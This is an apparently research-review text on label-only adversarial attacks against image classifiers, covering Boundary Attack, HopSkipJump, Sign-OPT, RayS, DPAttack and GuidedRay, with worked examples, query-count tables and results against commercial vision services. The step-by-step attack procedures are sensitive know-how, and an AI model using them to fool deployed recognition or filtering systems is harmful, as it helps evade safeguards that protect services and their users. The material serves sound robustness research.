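Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked on ImageNet networks without a surrogate. In an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from pure noise, drawing every pixel value at random until the classifier returns a label other than the original one. In a targeted attack, the starting picture is any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class. The attacker then repeats these steps:

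1. Draw random noise and scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
2. Add the noise, then adjust the result so that its distance from the original is unchanged. This is a sideways step.
3. Query the result. If the classifier returns the original label, discard the step and start again.
4. Otherwise, move a small fraction ε of the distance towards the original and query again. Keep the new picture if it is still misclassified.

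If the starting picture is at an L2 distance of 40 from the original, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first sideways step has length 4 and the first step towards the original has length 0.4. After 100 successful rounds, the distance is 40 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 14.6.

The attacker adjusts both fractions during the attack. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should stay in the wrong class. A much lower share means the steps are too long for the shape of the boundary, so the attacker reduces δ. If the share is near or above half, the attacker can increase δ. The attacker adjusts ε in the same way, using the success rate of the inward steps, and stops when ε has shrunk almost to zero.

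The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for another, DeepFool. But the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and backwards 37 times. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture clearly showed a cat after about 10,000 queries, and the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

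The Boundary Attack never uses a gradient, so gradient masking does not stop it. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. A simple white-box attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. Its median squared perturbation was 1.2 times as large as on an ordinary network for the handwritten digits, and 2.3 times as large for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues also used the attack against two commercial recognition models.

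### HopSkipJump: estimating which way the boundary faces

The Boundary Attack discards every step that ends in the original class. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those steps too, because they help locate the boundary. In what follows, x* is the original picture and φ(x) is the result of querying the classifier on picture x, which is +1 if x is misclassified in the way the attacker wants and −1 if not. Each round of HopSkipJumpAttack has three stages.

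In the first stage, the attacker finds the boundary by binary search on the line between the misclassified picture and the original. Suppose the classifier labels the starting picture "dog", its L2 distance from the original cat picture is 40, and the label changes when a blend contains 35% of the starting picture. The search then runs as follows:

| Query | Share of starting picture | Label | Remaining interval | Distance of closest "dog" blend |
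|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | dog | 0 to 0.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | cat | 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.375 | dog | 0.25 to 0.375 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | cat | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | cat | 0.34375 to 0.375 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.359375 | dog | 0.34375 to 0.359375 | 14.375 |

The attacker keeps the upper end of the interval, because that blend is still misclassified. Six queries have reduced the distance from 40 to 14.375, and the boundary is at 14. HopSkipJump continues until the interval is no longer than d^(−3/2) times the length of the line, where d is the number of values in the picture. For 150,528 values this takes 26 queries. The L-infinity version uses a limit of d⁻², which takes 35 queries.

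In the second stage, the attacker estimates the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary that points into the wrong class. They send B probes around the boundary picture xₜ and compute:

v = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(xₜ + δu_b)·u_b

Each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and δ is a small constant. Each direction counts positively if its probe returns the wrong class and negatively if the probe returns the original class.

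To see why this works, let n be the true normal and suppose the boundary is flat at this scale. Then φ is the sign of n·u, so each term in the sum is sign(n·u)·u. Its component along n is |n·u|, which is never negative. Its components in all other directions are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average out.

In two dimensions, let the true normal be (0.8, 0.6), and let the attacker probe in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The classifier returns the wrong class for the first three and the original class for the fourth, so the attacker reverses the fourth to (0.8, −0.6). The average of the four is then (0.6, 0.3), which is about 10 degrees from the true normal.

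HopSkipJump uses 100√t probes in round t. In a picture of 150,528 values, the first round's 100 probes give an estimate whose cosine with the true normal to the boundary is only about 0.02. As with NES, a weak bias in the right direction is enough. Little of the weakness comes from having only labels, since the cosine would rise by a factor of only about 1.25 if the attacker could also measure how far each probe landed from the boundary.

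The estimate requires the picture to be extremely close to the boundary. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the normal, so a probe of length δ typically moves the picture only δ/√d, or δ/388, towards or away from the boundary. If the picture were much further from the boundary than this, nearly all the probes would return the same label. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the length of the line they had just searched. A probe then typically moves the picture d^(−3/2) of that length towards or away from the boundary, which equals the limit of the binary search.

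Even so, the two labels rarely come back equally often. The final version of the estimate therefore subtracts the average answer φ̄ from each answer:

v = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ_b (φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄)·u_b

If 70 of 100 probes return the wrong class, φ̄ is 0.4. Those 70 probes each have a weight of 0.6, and the other 30 each have a weight of −1.4.

In the third stage, the attacker moves the picture along v. The step length in round t starts at the current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new picture is misclassified. This step usually moves the picture away from the original, but the next binary search then ends closer to it. For example, if the original is at (0, 0) and everything above the line y = 3 is misclassified, an attacker on the boundary at (4, 3) starts at a distance of 5. In round 1, the step has length 5 and leads straight up to (4, 8). The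 binary search from there back to the original meets the boundary at (1.5, 3), a distance of 3.35. Round 2 reduces the distance to 3.11, close to the minimum of 3.

Chen and colleagues prove that steps of this kind converge to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may not be the closest one on the boundary. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient and that the steps shrink slightly faster than the 1/√t used in the algorithm.

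The median L2 distances that they measured on 100 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 as the victim, were as follows:

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

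With the L2 budget of 5 that is common for score-based attacks, untargeted HopSkipJump would have succeeded on more than half the pictures within 5,000 queries, but the targeted version would have failed on most of them even after 20,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack can get stuck in a poor position because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class. They also note that all these attacks rely on querying near the boundary, so a service could hamper them by returning "unknown" for pictures it is unsure about.

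### Searching for the shortest direction

A second family of attacks turns the labels into a quantity that does have a slope. Cheng and colleagues take a direction θ from the original picture x₀ and define g(θ) as the distance to the first misclassified picture in that direction:

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀ }

Here f returns the top label and y₀ is the original label. In a targeted attack, f must return the target class. Turning θ slightly usually changes the distance slightly, so g is continuous even though the label is not. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g.

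The attacker can measure g by binary search, and then estimate its slope with one-sided finite differences:

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)]/β · u

The researchers set β to 0.005 and averaged the result over 20 random directions u. Since θ + βu is close to θ, the distance in the new direction should be close to the old one. The attacker starts at the old distance, changes it by 1% at a time until the label flips, and runs the binary search only between the last two distances tried. Each value of g still takes tens of queries, so one estimate of the slope takes hundreds.

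This attack, called OPT, does not need the classifier to have a gradient. Within 30,000 queries, it found changes too small for a person to notice that made a classifier built from decision trees predict the wrong label.

The evidence on whether OPT improves on the Boundary Attack is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, OPT reached a mean L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. In the HopSkipJump experiments, OPT did better at 5,000 queries, with a median distance of 13.91, but worse at 20,000, when its median was 5.26 and the Boundary Attack's was 2.71. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because one gives means and the other medians, and the settings differed.

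The attacker can save most of OPT's queries by asking only whether g rises or falls. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, do this with a single query. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 14 in the current direction. The attacker turns the direction slightly and queries the picture at distance 14 in the new direction. If the classifier returns the original label, the boundary is further away there. If it returns another label, the boundary is closer. With Q random turns u_q, the estimate is:

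ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ_q sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ))·u_q

In each round, Sign-OPT moves the search direction against the estimated gradient of the distance to the decision boundary, and measures that distance accurately only once. Cheng and colleagues report that it needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. Like HopSkipJump, it averages random directions, each weighted by a sign from a single query near the boundary. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT ended with slightly smaller perturbations.

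They also prove a convergence bound. After T rounds, the expected size of the gradient of g is at most of the order of √d/√T + d/√Q, where d is the number of values in the picture and Q is the number of turns per round. For a picture of 150,528 values and a typical 200 turns per round, the second term is about 10,600 before any constant factor, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for attacks on full-size pictures.

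### RayS: trying signs instead of slopes

Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker can restrict the search to directions in which every value changes by the same amount, either up or down. RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) does this because, as with Square Attack, successful L-infinity perturbations tend to push almost every value to the limit. A direction is then a list of plus and minus signs, and its distance r to the boundary is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation.

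RayS starts with a plus sign for every value, which brightens the whole picture. The attacker flips the signs in one half of the list, then the other, and keeps each flip only if it reduces r. Later rounds do the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

Consider a toy picture of four numbers with a margin of 0.8, which the attacker cannot see. Raising the second or third number by one unit would lower the margin by 1 or 4, and raising the first or fourth would increase it by 2 or 1. Assume that these slopes are constant and that the values have room to change. With all plus signs, the margin falls by −2 + 1 + 4 − 1 = 2 per unit, so the boundary is at 0.8/2 = 0.40. The search continues like this:

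| Signs tried | Distance to the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.40 | start |
| − − + + | 0.20 | keep |
| − − − − | never reached | drop |
| + − + + | never reached | drop |
| − + + + | 0.13 | keep |
| − + − + | never reached | drop |
| − + + − | 0.10 | keep |

The final signs are the best possible ones, and the attacker has found them without measuring a slope.

Measuring r accurately for each promising direction uses many queries. *ADBA* (2024) presents a variant that instead compares two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one of them gives a misclassified picture, the attacker keeps that one. If both do, the attacker reduces the distance until the two give different answers or the search reaches a step limit.

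### Choosing a better start and better blocks

RayS and ADBA both start with all plus signs and divide the image into equal blocks, regardless of what it shows. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, change both the starting signs and the division into blocks in an untargeted attack called DPAttack.

To choose the starting signs, the attacker divides the picture into small squares, for example 8 × 8 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform to each. They measure how much each frequency varies from square to square, draw random noise with the same variation, and turn it back into pixels. The signs of the resulting changes form the starting direction. These steps need no queries, but choosing the best square size for a picture takes about 15. On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 in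 this direction, compared with 0.518 in the RayS starting direction.

The researchers' explanation is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies in which natural pictures vary most. Their measurements only partly support this. For brightness, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 for a vision transformer but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. For the two colour channels, ResNet-50's correlations were above 0.9, but the networks were much less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness.

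The starting signs form patches of plus and minus. DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs as a unit instead of cutting through these patches. It flips groups of runs, gradually making the groups smaller. An ImageNet picture then has between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the square size, instead of about 150,000 values. DPAttack compares groups in pairs, much as ADBA does, but also stores promising directions that ADBA would discard.

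The paper's theory begins with RayS. A white-box attacker can use the sign of the gradient as the direction, and Liu and colleagues prove that RayS approaches this choice. If s is the list of the gradient's signs and d̂ is the final direction from RayS, then:

s·d̂ ≥ (‖∇L‖₁/G) · (1 − ϖ)

The left side is the number of signs that agree minus the number that disagree. ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, G is an upper bound on the largest one, and ϖ is the total relative error from choosing blocks that were not the best available. In the toy picture above, the absolute slopes are 2, 1, 4 and 1, so with no errors the guarantee is 8/4 = 2, or at least three correct signs out of four, and the search found all four. The guarantee is weak when a few slopes are much larger than the rest, and there is no guarantee when ϖ reaches 1.

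Three further theorems concern DPAttack itself:

- The starting signs agree with the gradient's signs more often than chance, on average, if the noise is sufficiently correlated with the gradient.
- After any number of queries, searching by runs gives at least as many correct signs on average as searching by equal blocks. This assumes that the gradient's signs form patches and that the start is already slightly better than chance.
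- If the gradient's signs form K patches, equal blocks need at least on the order of Σ log₂(d/|B_k|) queries to recover them, where |B_k| is the size of patch k. Searching by runs needs at most on the order of Σ γ_k, where γ_k is the number of starting runs that overlap patch k.

The condition in the first theorem is hard to meet, because noise drawn without knowledge of the network is just as likely to have every sign reversed. Its average agreement with a fixed gradient is therefore no better than chance, whatever its frequencies. The third result favours DPAttack when γ_k is small, and the researchers measured values close to 1. But they also found that the strongest slopes in convolutional networks change sign at almost every pixel. A one-pixel patch always overlaps exactly one run, but flipping that run also flips any neighbours in it that need the opposite sign.

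The experiments are better evidence for the method. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, with an L-infinity threshold of 0.05:

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
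| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is largest with very few queries and disappears by 5,000. The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. When Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, its median L-infinity distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so the attack would have met a threshold of 0.05 on more than half the images. Different code, settings or network weights might explain the gap.

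In a separate test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, the new start and the new blocks improved the attack only when used together. With ADBA's equal blocks, the frequency-based start and the all-plus start both succeeded on 75.5% of the pictures. Searching by runs raised the success rate of the frequency-based start to 85.5% but left the all-plus start at 75.5%, because the all-plus start contains no pattern to follow.

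### Finding a first direction in targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker needs a direction that reaches one particular class, and most directions never do. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by starting from a picture of the target class. An attack that uses only signs cannot simply do the same, because a sign specifies whether to raise or lower a value but not by how much. Suppose the original picture has the values (0.2, 0.5) and the target-class picture has (0.9, 0.6). Both differences are positive, so the direction is (+, +), which leads through points such as (0.5, 0.8) but never through (0.9, 0.6).

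*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such directions still reach the target class at some distance. On ImageNet, only 0.5% of those derived from pictures of other classes did, compared with 10.1% of those derived from pictures of the target class.

Trying many similar directions helps little. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers made sets of 200 directions from target-class pictures. About as many directions reached the target class in the least varied sets (38%) as in the most varied (40%), but 27% of the least varied sets contained no working direction, compared with 2% of the most varied. If the directions had succeeded or failed independently, a set of 200 would almost never have failed completely.

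GuidedRay therefore generates varied directions and spends one query on each:

1. Take a picture of the target class and alter it at random, by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Compare it with the original and keep only the signs of the differences.
3. Query one point in that direction, at the same L2 distance from the original as the altered picture.
4. If the classifier returns the target class, find the boundary by binary search and continue with RayS. Otherwise, discard the direction and go back to step 1.

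A discarded direction might have worked at another distance, but checking would take more queries. Yuan and colleagues report that 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet pictures of the target class passed the one-query test. This conflicts with their figure of 10.1%, which came from checking 200 distances in each direction. Testing one distance should not find more working directions than testing 200, so at least one figure probably reflects a different setting or an error.

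The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the network DenseNet-121 and an L-infinity threshold of 0.2. Every attack except RayS used one target-class picture. Tangent and Bounce are other attacks that start from a misclassified picture and move it closer to the original.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
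| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| Tangent | 14.7% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| Bounce | 12.8% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

A threshold of 0.2 allows every value to change by up to 51 brightness levels out of 256, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. RayS was also at a disadvantage because it had no picture of the target class. On CIFAR-100, using such a picture to set RayS's starting signs improved its results only modestly.

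GuidedRay seems to fail on ImageNet mostly because it does not find a first direction. In a separate test with up to 10,000 queries, it found one for 42.0% of the pictures, barely more than the 40.2% on which the full attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. Increasing the number of pictures of the target class to 30 raised the success rate at 5,000 queries to 77.4%.

On the smaller CIFAR images, with a stricter threshold of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded within 5,000 queries on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 and 30.4% of CIFAR-100. The best competing attack, Bounce, reached 69.5% and 26.1%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet at the same threshold, GuidedRay and RayS were almost equal, at 93.9% and 93.4%, because almost any starting direction leads to some wrong class.

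## How many queries an attack needs

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack makes about 1.2 million queries per picture, while Liu and colleagues report a median of 39 for DPAttack. Both attacks use only the label and succeed with any wrong class. Much of the gap comes from when they stop. The Boundary Attack keeps shrinking the perturbation, while DPAttack stops once no value differs from the original by more than 0.05. The number of queries also depends on the size of the picture, how much information each answer gives, whether the attack is targeted, and how robust the victim is.

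### Random directions in large pictures

Let g be the gradient and u a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. Turn the coordinate axes so that g points along the first one. The cosine of the angle between u and g is then just the first entry of u, up to its sign. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d:

E[cos²(u, g)] = 1/d

A typical cosine is therefore 1/√d. This is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 values and 0.0026 for an ImageNet picture of 150,528.

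An attacker can estimate the gradient better by measuring the slope along m random directions and combining the results, as in NES. The directions are almost at right angles, so their squared cosines with the gradient add up, and the estimate has a cosine of about √(m/d) with the gradient as long as m is much smaller than d. A cosine of 0.1 takes about 31 directions on CIFAR-10 and 1,505 on ImageNet.

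Drawing random sign patterns and keeping only the best one is far less efficient than combining their measurements. Liu and colleagues prove that −ln(δ)·e^(Cdζ²) draws are enough to find a pattern with a cosine of at least ζ with probability 1 − δ, where C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture with C = 1, ζ = 0.1 and a 50% chance of success, this comes to 1.5 × 10¹³ draws. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is only 195.) The bound is loose, and about 47 million draws are enough if the gradient is spread evenly over the picture, but that is still more than a million times the 31 measurements needed when the attacker combines them.

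### Perturbation budget and robustness

A simple model connects the cosine to the budget. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance r from the original picture. A perturbation of length ε crosses it if its cosine with the shortest route is at least r/ε. Setting √(m/d) equal to r/ε gives:

m ≈ d·(r/ε)²

Doubling the perturbation budget ε cuts the number of directions to a quarter, and doubling the distance r to the boundary multiplies that number by four. If r is larger than ε, no number of queries is enough.

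Under an L-infinity budget, most of the dependence on d disappears. An attacker who changes all d values by ε produces a perturbation of L2 length ε√d, which grows with d as fast as the cosine shrinks. The number of directions is then on the order of (r/ε)². For Inception v3, where white-box attacks needed a mean L2 distance of 0.37, a budget of 0.05 would give fewer than 100 directions. NES averaged 1,735 queries on that network under L-infinity, so the model is useful for comparing query counts but not for predicting them.

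Experiments by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 100 queries, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack succeeded on 13.5%, 32.5% and 51.0% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet images, which have 49 times as many values, they succeeded on 25.0%, 49.5% and 66.0%. The comparison is rough because the victims were different networks, but it provides no evidence that larger images take more queries under this norm. With an L2 budget of 5, DPAttack succeeded on only 63.5% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, compared with 100% under L-infinity.

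Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, moves the boundary further from the original pictures. With 1,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, DPAttack's success rate was 97.5% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 48.5% on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. Changing the budget on the robust network had a large effect:

| L-infinity budget | DPAttack success rate on the robust network |
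|---|---|
| 0.03 | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% |
| 0.10 | 86.5% |

### Scores, labels and targets

Near the boundary, an attacker loses little by seeing labels instead of scores. Labels lower the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients by a factor of about 1.25, which the attacker can make up for by sampling 1.57 times as many directions. Each direction takes one query with labels, compared with two for a symmetric difference of scores. Label-only attacks need extra queries mostly to find the boundary and return to it after every step, which took 26 queries per search in the HopSkipJump example.

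Attacks with intermediate access can also need many queries. Targeted NES took about four times as many when the classifier returned only the top class and its probability.

A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, while an untargeted attack on an ImageNet network can cross whichever of 999 class boundaries is nearest. The pixel version of SimBA took about seven times as many queries when it was targeted. Liu and colleagues add that a target class's regions are narrower and their boundaries more curved. On a curved boundary, the attacker's estimate of the normal at one point becomes inaccurate a short distance away.

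### Restricting the search to smooth changes

An attacker can reduce d by searching only some of the possible perturbations. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) did this by changing how existing attacks draw random noise. The attacker draws random numbers for the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, sets the rest to zero, and converts the result back into pixels. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers to choose, one sixty-fourth of the original 150,528.

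The restriction is useful only if the smaller space still contains good perturbations. To check, the researchers ran a white-box attack inside it:

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Numbers to choose | White-box success rate | Mean squared change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ |
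| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ |

At one eighth, the squared perturbation was 2.5 times as large but the search space was 64 times smaller, so in the flat-boundary model the attacker would need about 26 times fewer directions.

The measured savings were much smaller. When Guo and colleagues ran NES with and without the low-frequency restriction, the restricted version needed about half as many queries, with a median of around 12,000 for a targeted attack. That is no lower than the 11,550 in the original NES paper, so the saving holds only within Guo and colleagues' own set-up. For the untargeted Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, they report a fourfold reduction, to a median of about 1,000. Part of this reduction comes from also fixing the size of the sideways step, which they say halves the number of queries.

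The choice of frequencies matters as well as the size of the search space. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) compared low frequencies with high, middle and randomly chosen ones, and the low frequencies always gave the highest success rates. This advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and SimBA's cosine waves brought no benefit there either.

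Low-frequency sampling has since become standard in query attacks. *QEBA* (2020) uses it in a label-only attack that follows the decision boundary, and *GSBA^K* (2025) uses it in a score-based attack, where keeping a quarter of the frequencies in each direction leaves 9,408 numbers to sample.

### Taking directions from a surrogate

An attacker can get a direction from a surrogate model without querying the victim. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the victim's, it is as good as an estimate from 1,505 random directions on an ImageNet picture. The attacker can start from an adversarial example computed on the surrogate, or use the surrogate to decide which changes to test.

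In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured the second approach with ECLIPSE, a targeted, score-based attack. The attacker first uses the surrogate to make a heatmap of the regions that most influence its prediction. They then measure slopes at randomly chosen values inside those regions, blur the results so that each measurement also affects neighbouring values, and shift the picture accordingly. They keep the new picture if the target's score rises.

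The researchers altered pictures of cats so that a ResNet152V2 victim classified them as dogs, using a DenseNet-201 surrogate that they had trained on 12 ImageNet classes. The attack took a median of 8,125 queries with the surrogate, 18% fewer than the 9,880 it took without the surrogate. Blurring reduced the median more, since the attack took 12,870 queries without blurring. The counts varied so widely between pictures, with an interquartile range of more than 11,000 queries, that some of the 18% reduction could be chance.

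The heatmap makes only modest use of the surrogate, since it shows where to search but not which way to change a pixel. Attacks that use the surrogate's gradient could save more queries, but they depend on how closely the surrogate and the victim agree. Liu and colleagues note that such attacks get much worse when one model is a convolutional network and the other a transformer, or when the pictures come from a different domain. Using several surrogates reduces the problem.

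### Lower bounds from theory

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove lower bounds on the number of queries needed to attack classifiers with two classes. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training examples. After q label queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation of at most ε for every possible input. The attack succeeds if these perturbations cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack would. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds with high probability (99% in the main definition).

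Their main theorem gives the bound:

q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ)/s]

Here κ is the allowed probability of failure, and s is the largest share of the possible trained classifiers on which any single plan works. The proof is a counting argument. The answers to q yes-or-no questions have at most 2^q patterns, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Each plan works on at most a share s of the classifiers, and together the plans must work on a share of at least 1 − κ. If no plan works on more than one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

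A classifier is therefore harder to attack if its decision boundary varies a lot with the training examples. Głuch and Urbanke apply this to two artificial tasks:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example. For data on two parallel line segments, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples, because the boundary in one place reveals little about the boundary elsewhere. If the classifier were a straight line instead, two binary searches would locate it.
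- A quadratic neural network separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions with an ellipsoid. The proposed lower bound is proportional to d, but the proof covers only a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one cap of a sphere. For the real network, the bound rests on a conjecture.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, greater accuracy raises the lower bound on queries. The bound grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. Even at an error rate of one in a million, it guarantees only that an attack needs about 17 queries, if a white-box attacker could succeed on half of all inputs.

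The attacker in the theorem has to prepare for all inputs at once, so these results do not give the number of queries needed to attack one particular photograph. Preparing for all inputs is closer to training a surrogate than to running SimBA or HopSkipJump. An attacker with one target can explore only the boundary near that picture, so DPAttack's median of 39 queries does not contradict a bound proportional to d. The theory also does not cover classifiers that return scores, and its examples are far simpler than networks trained on photographs.

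### Tests on commercial services

Early tests on live services needed hundreds or thousands of queries. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train surrogates for models hosted by Amazon and Google. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision with the version of NES that works from partial scores. Guo and colleagues fooled the same service that year with about 1,000 queries, using the low-frequency Boundary Attack. The 2019 SimBA test allowed up to 5,000 queries per picture.

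Liu and colleagues tested four services in their 2026 paper, with untargeted attacks that used only the top label. The medians cover successful attacks:

| Service | L-infinity budget | ADBA: success rate | ADBA: median queries | DPAttack: success rate | DPAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 0.05 | 83% | 61 | 100% | 23 |
| Google | 0.05 | 53% | 26 | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 0.05 | 33% | 25 | 75% | 23 |
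| Baidu | 0.05 | 65% | 25 | 90% | 21 |
| Imagga | 0.1 | 99% | 41 | 100% | 16 |
| Google | 0.1 | 68% | 24 | 100% | 15 |
| Tencent | 0.1 | 56% | 33 | 97% | 17 |
| Baidu | 0.1 | 80% | 24 | 99% | 16 |

The paper's general sample size is 200 pictures, but its success rates for the services are all whole numbers. That would be unlikely with 200 pictures unless the researchers rounded, so these tests may have used fewer. ADBA's low success rates and low medians on Google, Tencent and Baidu also suggest a cap of a few dozen queries, which would disadvantage the slower attack.

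The 21 queries are not directly comparable with the 1,000 of 2018, because the older attack tried to make the perturbation as small as possible, while DPAttack changes nearly every value by the maximum allowed. A new top label can also be only a minor error on a service with overlapping labels, such as "cat" and "kitten". The SimBA test was stricter and required all of a picture's original top three labels to disappear.

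### What query counts leave out

An attack that needs few queries may still produce a picture that is useless in practice. Panebianco and colleagues checked whether adversarial pictures still worked after JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads. They also trained a detector to recognise them by their frequency patterns, and asked 127 people to rate how altered the pictures looked. The L-infinity budget was 0.1 in the first two tests and 0.05 in the survey.

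| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Detector's AUC | Rated "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

A picture survived if compression lowered the target's score by less than 0.05. The AUC measures how well the detector separates altered from original pictures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

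Square Attack and SimBA-DCT needed the fewest queries. But Square Attack's images were the easiest to detect, and more than half of the respondents called them "very much visible". DPAttack's images probably have a similar problem, since it also pushes almost every value to the limit. The researchers recruited respondents through a student mailing list and social media and infer that most were under 30, so the ratings may not represent the wider public. Asking respondents beforehand whether they knew what an adversarial example was may also have made them more suspicious than ordinary viewers.

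The paper's conclusion reports "adversarial success in 89% of cases" for ECLIPSE after compression, but that figure is the share of pictures whose target score fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the target's score passes 0.5, so a fall of nearly 0.3 could easily undo the attack. The survival rate of 18.67% is the safer measure.

SimBA-DCT's poor result seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' claim that low-frequency perturbations survive JPEG compression. The results probably differ because Guo and colleagues' attacker queried a classifier that compressed every input, so its outputs already reflected the compression. Panebianco and colleagues applied compression only after the attack had finished.

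### Typical query counts

The table gives published figures for attacks with different goals and levels of access. The means and medians for Square Attack and DPAttack cover only successful attacks.

| What the attacker sees | Goal | Attack | Victim and perturbation budget | Queries and success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | untargeted | Square Attack | ResNet-50, L-infinity 0.05 | mean 73; 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 |
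| Scores | untargeted | Square Attack | ResNet-50, L2 5 | mean 616; 99.3% | Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 |
| Scores | targeted | NES | Inception v3, L-infinity 0.05 | median 11,550; 99.2% | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 |
| Scores | targeted, cat to dog | ECLIPSE | ResNet152V2, L-infinity 0.1 | median 8,125 | Panebianco and colleagues, 2025 |
| Top class and its probability | targeted | NES | Inception v3, L-infinity 0.05 | median 49,624; 93.6% | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 |
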